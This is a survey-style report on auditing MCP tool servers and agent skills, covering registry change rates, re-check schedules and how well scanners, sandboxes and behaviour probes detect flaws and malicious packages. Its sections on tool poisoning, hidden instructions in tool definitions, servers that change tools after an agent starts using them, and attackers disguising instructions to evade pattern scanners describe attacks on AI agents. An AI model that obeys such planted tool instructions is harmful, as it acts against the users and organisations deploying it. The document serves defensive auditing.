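Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested MCP servers for security weaknesses. Padilla searched eleven sources in July 2026, including certificate logs, package registries and internet scanners, and found up to 4,110 candidates in a single run. Four runs found 640 working MCP servers, not counting those that demanded a login at first contact. Padilla could run the full set of tests on 414 of the 640. The others refused the test requests, sent replies that the testing program could not use, or had gone offline by the time it reached them.

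Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 no longer responded three days later. The panel of 1,000 was much more stable, with 68 of the 626 readable endpoints becoming unreachable over a month. Padilla's search probably caught more temporary servers, such as trial versions on free hosting platforms, whereas someone had deliberately registered those in the panel. An outside audit that takes weeks will suit registered servers better than those found by an internet scan.

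Getting past a login takes work even when a server allows strangers to register. Zhou and colleagues identified 2,428 servers that used OAuth, the common standard for granting an application access to an account. They focused on the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, because registering by hand with every server would have taken too long. After removing duplicates, broken servers and those that companies had restricted to their own users, they could test the login process on 119, about 5% of the original 2,428.

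### Local servers and their source code

An auditor can download local servers but may not get them to run. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* describes an attempt to start 400 local servers chosen at random from one package registry. Of these, 195 completed the opening handshake. Of the rest, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. Each server got one attempt, with no repairs, so a patient auditor would get more of them working. The same method succeeded with 16 of 24 hand-picked, well-known servers, which suggests that studies of popular servers give too favourable a picture.

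*My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports a similar loss on a larger scale. The researchers collected 21,097 listings from nine registries and tried to run 7,222 of them. Some of the losses were deliberate, because the study covered only local servers with public code. Automatic analysis of the source code produced results for 4,292 servers, about a fifth of the original list.

An outsider can also examine a server's source code, even if the server won't start. Kraishan tried to collect the code of all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and succeeded for 14,353. The other 33.7% could not be examined this way. Some 4,450 entries did not lead to a usable GitHub address, and another 2,548 pointed to projects that no longer existed on GitHub. Most of the remaining failures were projects without the kinds of files Kraishan was collecting.

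Kraishan took at most 40 files from each project and skipped very large ones, so a project could count as a success even if some of its code was missing. The scanning program recovered tool definitions from 4,238 of 13,051 projects. For the rest, an auditor would have had to read further or run the server to learn what tools it offered. The operator of a remote server is also not obliged to run the published code.

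Multiplying these shares together would not give the fraction of all tools that an outsider can examine, because the studies covered different populations and a server that requires a login may still have public source code. The shares do show that each method of inspection misses a large group, and that a claim to have "scanned the MCP ecosystem" means little without the number of servers left out.

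### What every public count misses

All these studies depend on public traces, so they miss private registries and the servers that companies run on internal networks. They also miss functions that a company writes directly into its own application, which may never appear under a name an outsider could search for. No public count shows how large this hidden group is. The shares for logins and missing code do not apply to it, because a company normally has access to its own servers and code.

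Download figures also miss built-in connectors, which are tools that the maker of an assistant supplies as part of the product, such as a link to the user's calendar. Stein recounts that an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and that Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar connectors to their own assistants in April and August 2025. Public servers can thus give early warning of what agents will be able to do, but when people switch to the built-in version, their use is no longer counted in the download figures.

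Agents can also write their own tools. An agent with a command line might write a short program to rename files, use it several times and delete it when the task is done. No registry would list that program. Stein expects that tracking public tools will stop being useful if agents routinely build what they need. Growth in public servers could then level off while the number of tools in use kept rising.

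### What the deployer's credentials add

An auditor working for the organisation that deploys an agent needs to examine only the endpoints that the organisation's agents can reach, rather than all 332,130. For most of these, the organisation already holds the credentials that the researchers lacked, so the auditor can read the tool lists behind logins, including those of servers restricted to business customers. The auditor can also connect to private servers from inside the network.

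The credentials should match the agent's own permissions, because tool lists can vary with authorization. Other details of the connection seem to matter less. Wang and colleagues requested tool lists with two different sets of declared application capabilities, and the tool names matched in all 108 successful comparisons in November.

With the organisation's permission, the auditor can also test tools that change things. For example, the auditor can run a "delete record" tool on a dummy record in a test account to see what it does, which an outsider could not responsibly do with a stranger's tool. The auditor can also inspect the settings of built-in connectors and read the code of the company's own functions. If the organisation logs the commands its agents run, the logs may include temporary programs the agents wrote. All of this depends on the organisation knowing which agents and servers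 it has, and company inventories are often incomplete.

Even with credentials, the auditor still needs the vendor's cooperation to see a remote server's code or the services it calls in turn.

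## How often listed tools change and which re-checking schedules notice

Even with the right credentials, an auditor sees a server only as it is on the day of the audit. The more often servers change, the sooner the auditor has to check again. Researchers have the best data on changes to registry records, the short entries a registry keeps on each server. They have much less data on changes to tool definitions and very little on changes to the code behind the tools.

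### Three months of the official registry

Bharti followed the official MCP registry from April 30 to July 28, 2026. A program fetched the registry every four hours and saved a copy whenever it had changed, which gave 120 observations over 88.6 days. For each server, Bharti computed one content hash of the whole record and another of its description alone. This description is a blurb of at most 100 characters about the whole server, separate from the descriptions of individual tools that the server sends to agents.

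Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals between observations, 75.2% had records that never changed. The other servers' records changed 15,805 times in total. The 5% of servers whose records changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes, and 350 servers had records that changed ten times or more.

To find out how quickly an audit goes out of date, Bharti counted how many of the servers listed on a given day changed at least once in the next 30 days. On average, 11.9% of records changed, but only 3.3% of descriptions did. Three separate 30-day periods gave 12.3%, 11.9% and 11.4% for whole records, so the monthly figure looks fairly steady. After 89 days, the averages were 19.1% for records and 6.9% for descriptions. The 89-day figures are less reliable because they come from servers listed in the first days of the study, when the registry was much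 smaller.

New servers change the most. Bharti followed a group of 5,594 servers from their first listing and found 20.2 record changes per 1,000 servers per day in the first week, falling to 6.9 by the tenth. A review done on the day a server is listed is therefore more likely to need repeating soon than a review of one that has been listed for months.

### Why the daily rate gives the wrong answer

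On a typical day, 1.465% of the records changed, but assuming that every server runs this risk each day gives at least three times as many changed servers as Bharti counted directly, over both 30 and 89 days. Under that assumption, a server has a 0.98535 chance of getting through one day unchanged. Its chance of getting through 30 days is 0.98535 to the power of 30, or 0.642, so 35.8% of servers should have changed by then. The same method predicts 73.1% after 89 days.

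The calculation fails because servers are not equally likely to change. In a hypothetical registry of 1,000 servers, the same 15 publish an update every day and the others never do. Compounding the daily rate of 1.5% predicts that more than a third of the servers will have changed after a month, but the true share is still 1.5%. The official registry is a milder case, since 4,652 servers made all 15,805 changes, an average of 3.4 each.

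The predicted figure of 35.8% is wrong, although publication dates appear to confirm it. In July, 36.7% of servers had a current version less than 30 days old, but that share includes servers that had only just joined the registry, and a server that publishes often gets a new date each time.

The share of servers that change in a month measures how much of an old audit is out of date, but it can underestimate the re-checking workload because a server that changes ten times may need ten re-checks. In the first version of the study, Bharti used the 3.3% share to estimate that an auditor would have about 20 changed descriptions to re-check each day. A direct count later gave 38.7 a day, because the estimate left out repeat changes and changes by servers added during the month.

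### Changes from one version to the next

Kraishan studied the registry's version history, which runs from September 2025 to August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version with the previous one, 37,160 comparisons in all, and looked for changes in the description, the software packages and the remote endpoints.

Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had made a silent change, in which the names and identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes. This is probably less serious than the word "silent" suggests, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, even if it only corrects a spelling mistake. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten their description at least once.

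Changes to a server's address are more worrying. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved a remote endpoint to a different host while keeping their registry name. An application that follows the listing would send its calls, and perhaps its user's data, to another machine, and the protocol has no notification for such a change. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine migrations, but an attacker who took over a publisher's account would leave the same kind of record.

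Such address changes seem to be rare in any one month. Wang and colleagues checked the registry history of the 1,000 remote entries in their panel and found that six listed a different address after a month. Three of the six belonged to one publisher, and another had only added a parameter to the end of its address. An auditor can catch these changes with little effort by storing the approved host and refusing to connect to any other until someone has investigated the move.

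Approving a server by name has another weakness, because a name can disappear from the registry and return. Bharti recorded 778 such returns in three months. The record had changed in 43 cases and the description in 12. Most servers came back unchanged, which suggests brief technical faults. The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a web domain, so a stranger could not simply claim an abandoned name. But Bharti had no ownership data and could not rule out that some names had changed owners.

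Changes also come early. Among the servers that changed, the median server first did so on the day it was published, and three quarters had done so within about a week. Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a review done at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. That conclusion leaves out the majority of servers, which never changed, and the delay appears to run from publication, when few people are likely to have installed the server. Publishers fixing mistakes soon after listing a server would also produce the same figure. Waiting a week before reviewing a new server would avoid some wasted work.

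Kraishan also compared the servers' histories with the results of a security scan. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. This does not show that the changes made them less safe, because the comparison did not adjust for project size. Projects with more code had more findings in Kraishan's data, and they may well publish more updates too. Silent changes could still help an auditor decide which servers to look at first, since they are visible without access to the source code.

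### How the two registry studies fit together

Bharti found that 24.8% of servers changed, while Kraishan found that 51.1% did. Kraishan's figure is higher mostly because it covers only servers with at least two versions, and a server with one version has had no chance to change its record. Of all 21,643 servers in Kraishan's data, 4,547 changed, or 21%, which is close to Bharti's figure.

The match is partly coincidence. Kraishan's history covers almost a year, which should raise the share, but tracks only three parts of the record, which should lower it. Bharti's hash covers every field over three months. Both studies tracked descriptions, and the longer period does give a higher figure for those. Kraishan found that descriptions had been rewritten on 15% of all servers, compared with 6.9% after 89 days in Bharti's data.

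A third count supports the view that most servers rarely change. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, found that 59.5% of 20,359 servers in the registry had published exactly once, compared with 59% in Kraishan's data.

The registry returns one record for each published version of a server, so anyone repeating these counts has to be careful not to count versions as separate servers. Sinha (2026), in *MCP Registry Census*, found 84,241 version records for 25,423 servers in late August, including 1,175 for a single server. Duplicate descriptions seemed to make up 74.6% of the registry when counted by version, but the figure was 3.6% when counted by server.

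### Changes in the tools themselves

A registry record can stay the same while the tools change, so these studies cannot show how stable the tools are. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, came closer by examining old versions of local servers. They downloaded the publication histories of 1,461 servers from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and kept the 515 they could run. Together, these had 9,273 versions and 6,436 distinct tools.

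By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and removed another 22.1%, leaving 45.4% unchanged. The most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. Someone who reviewed only the first version would have a poor idea of what the server now offers.

The rate for a typical server is probably lower, because Liu and colleagues studied unusually active projects. Their 515 servers averaged 18 versions each, while the average in Sinha's registry count was 3.3. They also examined only the first and latest versions and did not report the time between them, so the 54.6% cannot be converted to a monthly rate or compared with Bharti's 11.9%.

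Servers also tend to gain tools. Liu and colleagues found that the average number of tools rose from version to version, as did the number of inputs and the length of the descriptions. Bharti found a similar trend among 861 servers whose registry descriptions state how many tools they have. The stated number went up 248 times and down 17 times, and one server went from 8 tools to 27 in a day. These counts are publishers' own claims, but they suggest that a re-check should look for new tools as well as changes to old ones.

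Even well-meant changes can make agents less reliable. Liu and colleagues gave agents the same 201 tasks before and after a language model edited 123 working servers over five rounds, with instructions to keep the original functions intact. Another model scored the agents on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding tools and rewriting tool descriptions hurt performance most, while removing tools made little difference. Newer models may cope better with such changes.

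In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, it searched by city and found all of them. The edited tool still accepted city names, but its description now mentioned that another tool could supply station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just two stations and missed the rest. The new wording contained nothing a security scan should flag, and the tool still worked.

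A re-check has to cover the wording of a tool's definition as well as its input format. Lane points out that a rewritten description can change which tool an agent picks, yet it passes every test that compares only the structure of the tool's inputs. Registry versioning does not help much, because a publisher can mark a whole server as deprecated but cannot do this for a single tool, or give a date on which it will stop working.

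### Servers that stop answering

Some servers fail before anyone can re-check them. Liu and colleagues also tested 1,869 remote endpoints listed on the Smithery registry every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. In most failures, the server could still be reached but returned an error, which the researchers attribute to updates that had broken something. Some of these errors may instead come from a mismatch between the servers and the test program, but the reported error types are not enough to tell.

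The registry gives little indication when a remote endpoint stops answering without a login. In the panel that Wang and colleagues followed, 86 endpoints stopped doing so between October and November, and the registry still listed 78 of them at the same address.

An organisation needs a rule for tools it cannot re-check because their server is unavailable. Trusting the last review makes sense during a brief outage, but a server that disappears for three weeks may return with different code or a different operator. It would be safer to suspend the tool until the server responds and its definitions match the approved ones, though agents would lose some working time while someone compares the definitions.

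### Re-checking the servers that change most

Since so few servers account for most of the changes, an auditor with limited time might watch only those. Bharti tested this on the registry data. He ranked the servers by how often they changed in the first 44 days, selected the top 5%, and counted how many of the servers that changed afterwards were in that group. He then repeated the test using the first 60 days.

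The selected 5% of servers included 26% of the known servers whose records changed in any way in the first test and 29% in the second, compared with about 5% for a random selection of the same size. When servers were ranked by their past description changes, the selection included 19% and 21% of the known servers whose descriptions changed. These figures exclude servers that joined the registry after the ranking, which the method cannot catch. When Bharti included them, the selection caught 9% to 12% of the servers whose descriptions changed.

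Past changes help predict later ones. A server that had rewritten its description in the first half of the study was 4.8 times as likely as others to do so in the second half. But after 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description, barely enough to fill a 5% selection of 609. A larger selection would have to include servers with no past changes to rank them by.

The top 5% of servers accounted for 47% of all later record changes, which an auditor might report as "covering almost half of all changes". This can make the method look better than it is, because much of the 47% comes from the same few servers changing repeatedly. The number of distinct servers that changed is a better measure of how many outdated reviews the schedule will find.

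Ranking is still a reasonable way to choose servers when an auditor can re-check only a few, since it does four to six times better than choosing at random. But the auditor can't claim to be keeping the catalogue up to date this way, because most of the servers that change are not selected.

### Re-checking when the hash changes

Bharti recommends reviewing a description again as soon as its content hash no longer matches the one stored at the last review. In the last 30 days of the study, this would have required 38.7 re-checks a day in a registry of about 19,000 servers. A computer compares the hashes, so reviewers only need to read descriptions that have changed.

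Collecting the changes is also easy. The Model Context Protocol registry documentation describes a filter that returns only the servers updated since a given date. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* describes the same filter for a registry that an organisation can use to control which servers its AI tools may reach. Official records also carry a status, and "deleted" usually means that a server broke the registry's rules and may be spam or malware. An auditor should act on a change to that status the same day.

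Bharti also had evidence from a commercial scanner that he runs. It had judged 18,543 server descriptions, and 747 of the judgments (4%) referred to text that was no longer published. The scanner gave each judgment an expiry date, but only 13 of the 747 had expired. Re-checking based on expiry dates alone would therefore have missed almost all the outdated judgments, while a hash comparison would have found them.

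About half of the 747 were out of date from the start, because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry. The service now gives no verdict on a copy more than 24 hours old. Bharti has not released the data behind these counts, so other researchers cannot check them. Any monitoring system could have the same fault, because a hash comparison works only if the new hash comes from current text.

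The two hashes also have to be computed in exactly the same way. When Bharti first looked for outdated judgments, he found 781, but 34 were false alarms because the scanner had removed stray spaces before hashing and his check had not. Similarly, the same tools listed in a different order produce a different hash unless the program sorts them first.

Neither a match nor a mismatch shows whether the text is safe. Someone still has to read the new version, and if most alarms come from spelling corrections, reviewers may start to approve changes without reading them. Showing reviewers the old and new text side by side would let them clear small edits quickly.

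### Sweeping the whole catalogue

The alternative is a sweep, in which the auditor re-checks every server at a fixed interval, whether or not it appears to have changed. With N servers and an interval of C days, this takes N/C checks a day. For 19,000 servers, a weekly sweep needs about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630. The auditor notices a change within C days, or after C/2 days on average if changes happen at random times.

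The registry held 49,562 records by October 24, 2026, so the same sweeps would need at most about 7,100 and 1,650 checks a day. If descriptions still change at July's rate of 2.04 a day for every 1,000 servers, hash comparisons would trigger about 100 re-checks a day. The real number may be higher, since a fast-growing registry has a larger share of new servers.

| Schedule | Checks in July 2026 (about 19,000 servers) | Checks in October 2026 (49,562 records) | Longest wait before a changed description gets a re-check |
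|---|---|---|---|
| When the hash changes | 39 a day | about 100 a day | time between registry downloads |
| Weekly sweep | 2,700 a day | 7,100 a day | 7 days |
| Monthly sweep | 630 a day | 1,650 a day | 30 days |
| Top 5% by past changes | 950 per round | 2,480 per round | no limit for the other 95% |

Whether these numbers are manageable depends on what each check involves. A program can screen a 100-character description in seconds, so a public body could plausibly screen even 7,100 a day. No auditor is likely to review every tool in full each month. At 8.9 tools per server and an hour per tool, a monthly review of the October registry would occupy about 1,800 reviewers seven days a week.

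Bharti proposes using hash comparisons for known servers and a periodic sweep for new arrivals and everything else. New arrivals may not need to wait for the sweep, because a program that downloads the whole registry will find names that have no stored hash and can send them to a reviewer immediately. In October, the reviewer would have received roughly 350 new servers a day.

A sweep is still worth doing because it does not need an alarm to trigger it. It would have found the judgments that Bharti's scanner based on old copies. It also lets an auditor apply what they have learned since the last review. If researchers describe a new way of hiding instructions in tool definitions, thousands of definitions may need another look even though their hashes have not changed.

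The choice is easier for the example firm with 200 servers and 1,780 tools. Re-reviewing every tool each month would take 1,780 hours, or about eleven full-time reviewers. If the firm instead re-reviewed only the tools on servers whose registry records had changed, Bharti's monthly rate of 11.9% implies about 24 servers and 210 tools a month. That would take a little more than one reviewer's monthly hours, plus time for repeat changes. The firm might then also review every tool once or twice a year.

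### What registry hashes cannot detect

That saving depends on registry records changing whenever tools do, which may often not happen. The official registry holds no tool definitions. The operator of a remote server can rewrite a tool's description, add a tool that deletes files or replace the code behind an existing tool without changing the server's registry record. The server would then be among the 75% that "never changed" in Bharti's data. Bharti warns against treating that group as safe to leave unchecked, and says his figures don't show how long a finding about a live tool remains valid.

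To detect a changed definition, the auditor has to request the tool list from the server itself and compare its hash with the previous one. No registry filter reports which live tool lists have changed, so the auditor has to repeat the requests, and a change can go unnoticed for as long as the interval between them. For the example firm, checking 200 servers once an hour takes only 4,800 short requests a day, and a person has to review only the differences. The requests should use the agents' own credentials.

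A weekly sweep is much harder at the scale of the whole registry. Wang and colleagues counted 31,326 active entries with a suitable remote endpoint in October, so the sweep would have to contact about 4,500 a day. Judging by their November results, only about 55% of these would respond without a login. Local servers have to be started before they list their tools, and about half of those in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* never completed a connection.

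Little is known about how often live tool lists change over weeks or months. Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring it. They collected data on Smithery's remote servers at intervals and reported the mix of changes, but not the rate. The most common kinds of change were the same as in the npm packages, though remote servers had more changes to inputs and fewer to whole tools. Wang and colleagues requested tool lists in October and November, but compared tool names only within each month.

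Padilla tested for changes over a much shorter time. His program requested a server's tool list, waited 30 seconds or called a tool, and requested the list again. This could catch a server that changes its tools once an agent starts using them, but would miss one that changes them a week later. The results table counts any such cases under tool poisoning, along with hidden instructions and other attacks, so it gives no separate rate of change.

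Servers now attach a freshness time to their tool lists, which could help an auditor decide how often to re-check them. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced this value says that without it, an application could not tell a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second. But the value is only the server's own declaration, according to the protocol's guide to its Python kit. A dishonest operator could declare a freshness time of one hour and change the tools after a minute.

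Without a published rate, an organisation can measure how often its own tools change. It could request every tool list hourly for the first month, record the changes, and then choose a checking interval for each tool based on those records and on how much damage the tool could do. A payment tool might justify a check before every use, while a daily check could be enough for a weather tool.

Comparing tool lists does not detect changes in a remote server's code. The organisation can repeat its tests and compare the results, but a different result does not always mean the code has changed, since a tool such as a weather service normally returns different answers each day. Checking tool definitions, however often, would not reveal that an operator had started keeping copies of the data agents send.

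The rates in these studies come from public servers and should not be applied to a company's private tools. A company can make a review part of releasing each new version of its own functions, so it does not have to guess when they change. It has less control over the connectors built into an assistant, which the assistant's maker can update at any time. Hashing the definition of a browser or command-line tool misses almost all the changes that matter, because they happen in the websites and programs the agent reaches through the tool.

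## How well automated scanners and behaviour tests do in controlled studies

Software can easily detect that a tool has changed, but someone still has to decide whether the new version is safe. Researchers have tried to automate that decision with programs that search code for known mistakes, language models that look for ways to misuse tools, and tests that compare a tool's answers with earlier ones. For all of these methods, it matters how many of the alarms are correct (precision) and how many of the real problems are found (recall), both measured as shares of the total.

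### Searching code for known patterns

Kraishan ran a simple scanner on the published code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry. The scanner looked for 31 text patterns that suggest one of eight kinds of weakness, such as a server that accepts connections from anyone. It reported 4,719 findings, and 11.1% of the servers had at least one high-severity finding.

Kraishan labelled 414 cases by hand. These were 294 findings, 42 from each of seven classes, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Overall precision, the share of findings that were correct, was 0.56. It ranged from 0.93 for dependencies without a fixed version to 0.17 for command injection, in which an attacker's input ends up running as a command. A text pattern can detect a missing version number, but it cannot determine whether outside input can reach a command.

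The overall precision figure weights every class equally, although some are much more common than others. Weighting the classes by the number of servers affected raises precision to about 0.68. Kraishan corrected each class separately, which lowered the share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The share with command injection fell from 1.06% to 0.18%, so the raw scanner figure was about six times too high.

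This correction removes false alarms but does not add the weaknesses that the scanner missed. Two of the 120 files without findings contained a real weakness. The scanner passed more than 240,000 files, and if the same share of those had a weakness, it missed about 4,000, nearly as many as it reported. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two cases, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,200 to 14,000.

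The scanner found no tool poisoning, which is the use of hidden instructions in tool definitions and features in many published attacks. Kraishan puts the upper limit at 0.027% of servers, or about four of the 14,353. This limit looks too low, because the scanner could check only the definitions it had recovered, which came from 4,238 projects. Using that number instead gives an upper limit of about 0.09%.

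The result is good evidence that crude copies of the published attacks are rare in the registry, but weak evidence about careful attackers, who could disguise their instructions so that no pattern matches. Kraishan also could not measure how well the scanner detects poisoning, because there were no findings to label. The scan covered published code, but a remote server can send agents a definition that differs from the published one.

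### Following data from tool to tool

Pattern searches are also unsuited to finding harmful tool chains. Zha and colleagues found such chains with SCAN-MCP, a program that also looks for flaws in single tools. It analyses source code on the assumption that the server's developer is honest, so it looks for mistakes an attacker could exploit, not for malicious servers.

SCAN-MCP begins by matching each tool's name to the function that runs when an agent calls it. Developers register tools in many ways, so a language model proposes the match and ordinary code then confirms that the function exists and belongs to the tool. The program then collects this function and the local functions it calls.

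A language model then summarises each tool, listing where data enters, such as user input or a file, and which risky operations the tool performs, such as running a command or sending a network request. The model also judges, for each pair of tools, whether either could pass data to the other. These judgments form a graph, with tools as points and possible transfers as arrows.

The program follows the arrows and keeps only chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input, end in a dangerous operation and pass data between tools at least once. For each remaining chain or single-tool flaw, the model writes an example attack with a visible effect, such as a new file in a certain folder. An analyst can then run the attack on an isolated machine and check whether the effect occurs.

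SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 31% of the reports concerned tool chains. The researchers tried to confirm all 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 about tool chains. When they ran the last tool of each confirmed chain by itself, it never had the same effect, so a tool-by-tool review would probably have missed all 19. Some of the 26 unconfirmed reports may also be correct, because the analysts lacked the login or storage service needed to test them.

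Other scanners did worse than SCAN-MCP on the same 100 servers. The researchers confirmed 27 of 141 reports from Semgrep, a rule-based code scanner, 70 of 191 from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, and 64 of 126 from a language model that read the code without SCAN-MCP's other steps. Cisco's MCP scanner made only two reports, and both were wrong.

SCAN-MCP still missed 44 real single-tool flaws that the plain language model found, so it found at most 70% of those now known in the sample. Its filters caused some of the misses. With the filters off, it produced 369 more reports, of which 44 were real, so an analyst would have to check about eight extra reports for each extra flaw. The number of flaws that no scanner found is unknown.

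The computing takes little time or money. Matching tools to their code took about ten seconds and $0.007 per tool, or 90 seconds and $0.06 for an average server with 8.9 tools. Comparing that server's roughly 70 ordered pairs of tools would add about 31 seconds and $0.03. These figures leave out the model's search for flaws within each tool and the analysts' time. At an hour per report, one person would need about 15 years to confirm all 27,123 reports.

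The 83% may not hold for servers with 50 or more tools, because the sample included none of their tool-chain reports, which made up 31% of the total. SCAN-MCP is also limited to a single server, so it would leave more than 99% of the example firm's tool pairs untested. It could suit functions a company writes itself, but someone would have to adapt it to how the company registers them.

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a scanner that automates more of the confirmation. It traces outside input through a server's code, then tests the suspected flaw while the server is running. It raised no false alarms on a set of servers without known flaws of this type, but it missed kinds of flaw that it does not yet model, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes a database command. Padilla's tests of 414 servers already on the internet led to GitHub security advisories for 68 vulnerabilities.

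Tools are harder to assess from their descriptions alone. In the *VIPER-MCP* comparison, Cisco's scanner flagged harmless tools because its language model judged them by their described capabilities, and a legitimate, powerful tool can sound dangerous. Descriptions are also often wrong or incomplete. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers and found that 3,449 gave wrong meanings for inputs and 3,093 did not explain what their tools return.

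### Detecting packages that someone wrote to do harm

Malicious code is harder to test for than an honest developer's mistakes because attackers try to hide it. Much of the recent test data concerns agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Skills are not MCP tools, but in both cases someone has to judge whether a stranger's text and code are safe to give to an agent.

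*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined public collections into a test set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills, after removing duplicates and skills with conflicting labels. The study trained several simple classifiers to judge skills by their wording. When the training and test skills came from the same collections, the best classifier wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless skills. On collections not used in training, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but wrongly flagged 62.4% of harmless ones. It apparently treated unfamiliar wording, which is common in a growing registry, as suspicious.

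The ready-made scanners failed in other ways. Cisco's skill scanner flagged only 1.1% of harmless skills but caught just 2.5% of malicious ones. SkillSpector caught none. SkillFortify caught 25.3% but flagged 49.9% of harmless skills, so it was about twice as likely to flag a harmless skill as a malicious one. The researchers gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text and switched off SkillSpector's language model, so the full products may do better.

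More than three quarters of the skills in this benchmark are malicious. A real catalogue would presumably have far fewer, which would make false alarms a much bigger problem. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, the word-based classifier would catch about 96 of them but also flag 62.4% of the 9,900 harmless skills, or about 6,180. Only 1.5% of its alarms would be correct, hardly better than the 1% expected from picking skills at random. Cisco's scanner would catch two or three malicious skills and raise 109 false alarms.

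The classifier could still cut reviewers' reading by a third if they skipped the about 3,700 skills it would pass, only four of which would be malicious. The roughly 9,900 skills that Cisco's scanner passed would be almost as risky as the whole catalogue.

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, got better results by also running the skills. Their system searches a skill's files for suspicious patterns and has an AI agent try the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. The agent skips dangerous actions but records the skill's instructions. A group of language-model agents then judges the skill from all the evidence. In testing, the system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of 60 harmless ones.

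The sandbox made the biggest difference. The same language models caught 54 malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms when they had only the skill's content. With the sandbox evidence, they caught 63 and raised five false alarms. Adding only the pattern matches made them too cautious, and they caught 28. *AgentTrap* (2026), a test of how agents behave with malicious skills, likewise concludes that scanning files can reduce obvious risks but cannot show that an agent will handle a malicious skill safely.

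Truong-Le and colleagues also tested Cisco's skill scanner, which caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. Its recall in *Malicious SkillBench* was much lower, at 2.5%, probably largely because that test counted only high and critical alerts, while Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert. The two tests also used different skills. Auditors therefore need to know the alarm threshold to interpret a scanner's recall. Adding a small language model to Cisco's scanner made it worse, catching 68 malicious skills and flagging 40 harmless ones.

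The table applies these results to the same imaginary catalogue of 10,000 skills.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier on unfamiliar collections | 96 | 6,180 | 1.5% |
| SkillFortify | 25 | 4,940 | 0.5% |
| Cisco, high and critical alerts only | 2 or 3 | 109 | 2.2% |
| Cisco, any alert | 91 | 5,445 | 1.6% |
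| Truong-Le and colleagues' full system | 85 | 825 | 9.3% |

Even with the full system, more than 90% of alarms would be false, but reviewers would have about 910 skills to examine instead of 10,000. The system would miss 15 malicious skills. Because the test included only 60 harmless skills, the number of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 350 to 1,800. The system's development and test skills also came from the same sources, so it might do worse on unfamiliar skills, as the word-based classifier did.

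### When several scanners check the same item

A registry could run several scanners, hoping each will catch what the others miss. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, does this with a language-model scanner, a static code scanner and VirusTotal, a service that collects results from many antivirus engines. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the results for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446.

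To check the scanners, two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged any skill with a concern that deserved human review, which is a broader test than whether it was malicious. The language-model scanner found 61% of the skills they flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the static scanner 22%. The reviewers also flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed.

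These percentages apply to 276 skills for which the researchers had an exact archived copy, and they may differ for the rest of the registry. Even so, a pass from all three scanners did not make it safe to skip reviewing a skill. Scanner results are also a poor standard for judging other scanners. *Malicious SkillBench* excludes *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a large public dataset of scanner results, from its main test set because the dataset's labels are automated.

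### Checking a tool by its answers

An auditor without a tool's source code can still call the tool and compare its answers with earlier ones. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to check whether a tool still behaves as it did when an organisation approved it.

When a tool is approved, ProbeID generates up to 512 test queries that fit the tool's input format and stores the answers, leaving out details that always change, such as timestamps. For tools that only read data, the queries are harmless. Later, ProbeID sends a random selection of the same queries and scores each answer from 0 (matches the stored answer) to 1 (completely different). If the average score is too high, it rejects the tool. The selection has to stay secret, or an impostor could answer those queries correctly and misbehave on others.

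If a changed tool gives different answers to a share p of possible inputs, the chance that at least one of m random queries exposes the change is 1 − (1 − p)^m. Eight queries have a 94% chance of exposing a change that affects 30% of inputs, but only an 8% chance if it affects 1%. Raising that 8% to 95% takes about 300 queries.

ProbeID can also pick the right tool from N candidates with the same description. Chen and colleagues prove that its error probability is at most d if it uses more than (2/g²) × ln(2N/d) random queries, where g is the gap between the average scores of the right tool and the closest impostor. For a gap of 0.2, ten candidates and a 5% error probability, this gives about 300 queries. Increasing the number of candidates to 1,000 would raise that to only 530, but halving the gap instead would raise it to 1,200. Ruling out subtle changes therefore takes many more queries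 than ruling out large numbers of impostors.

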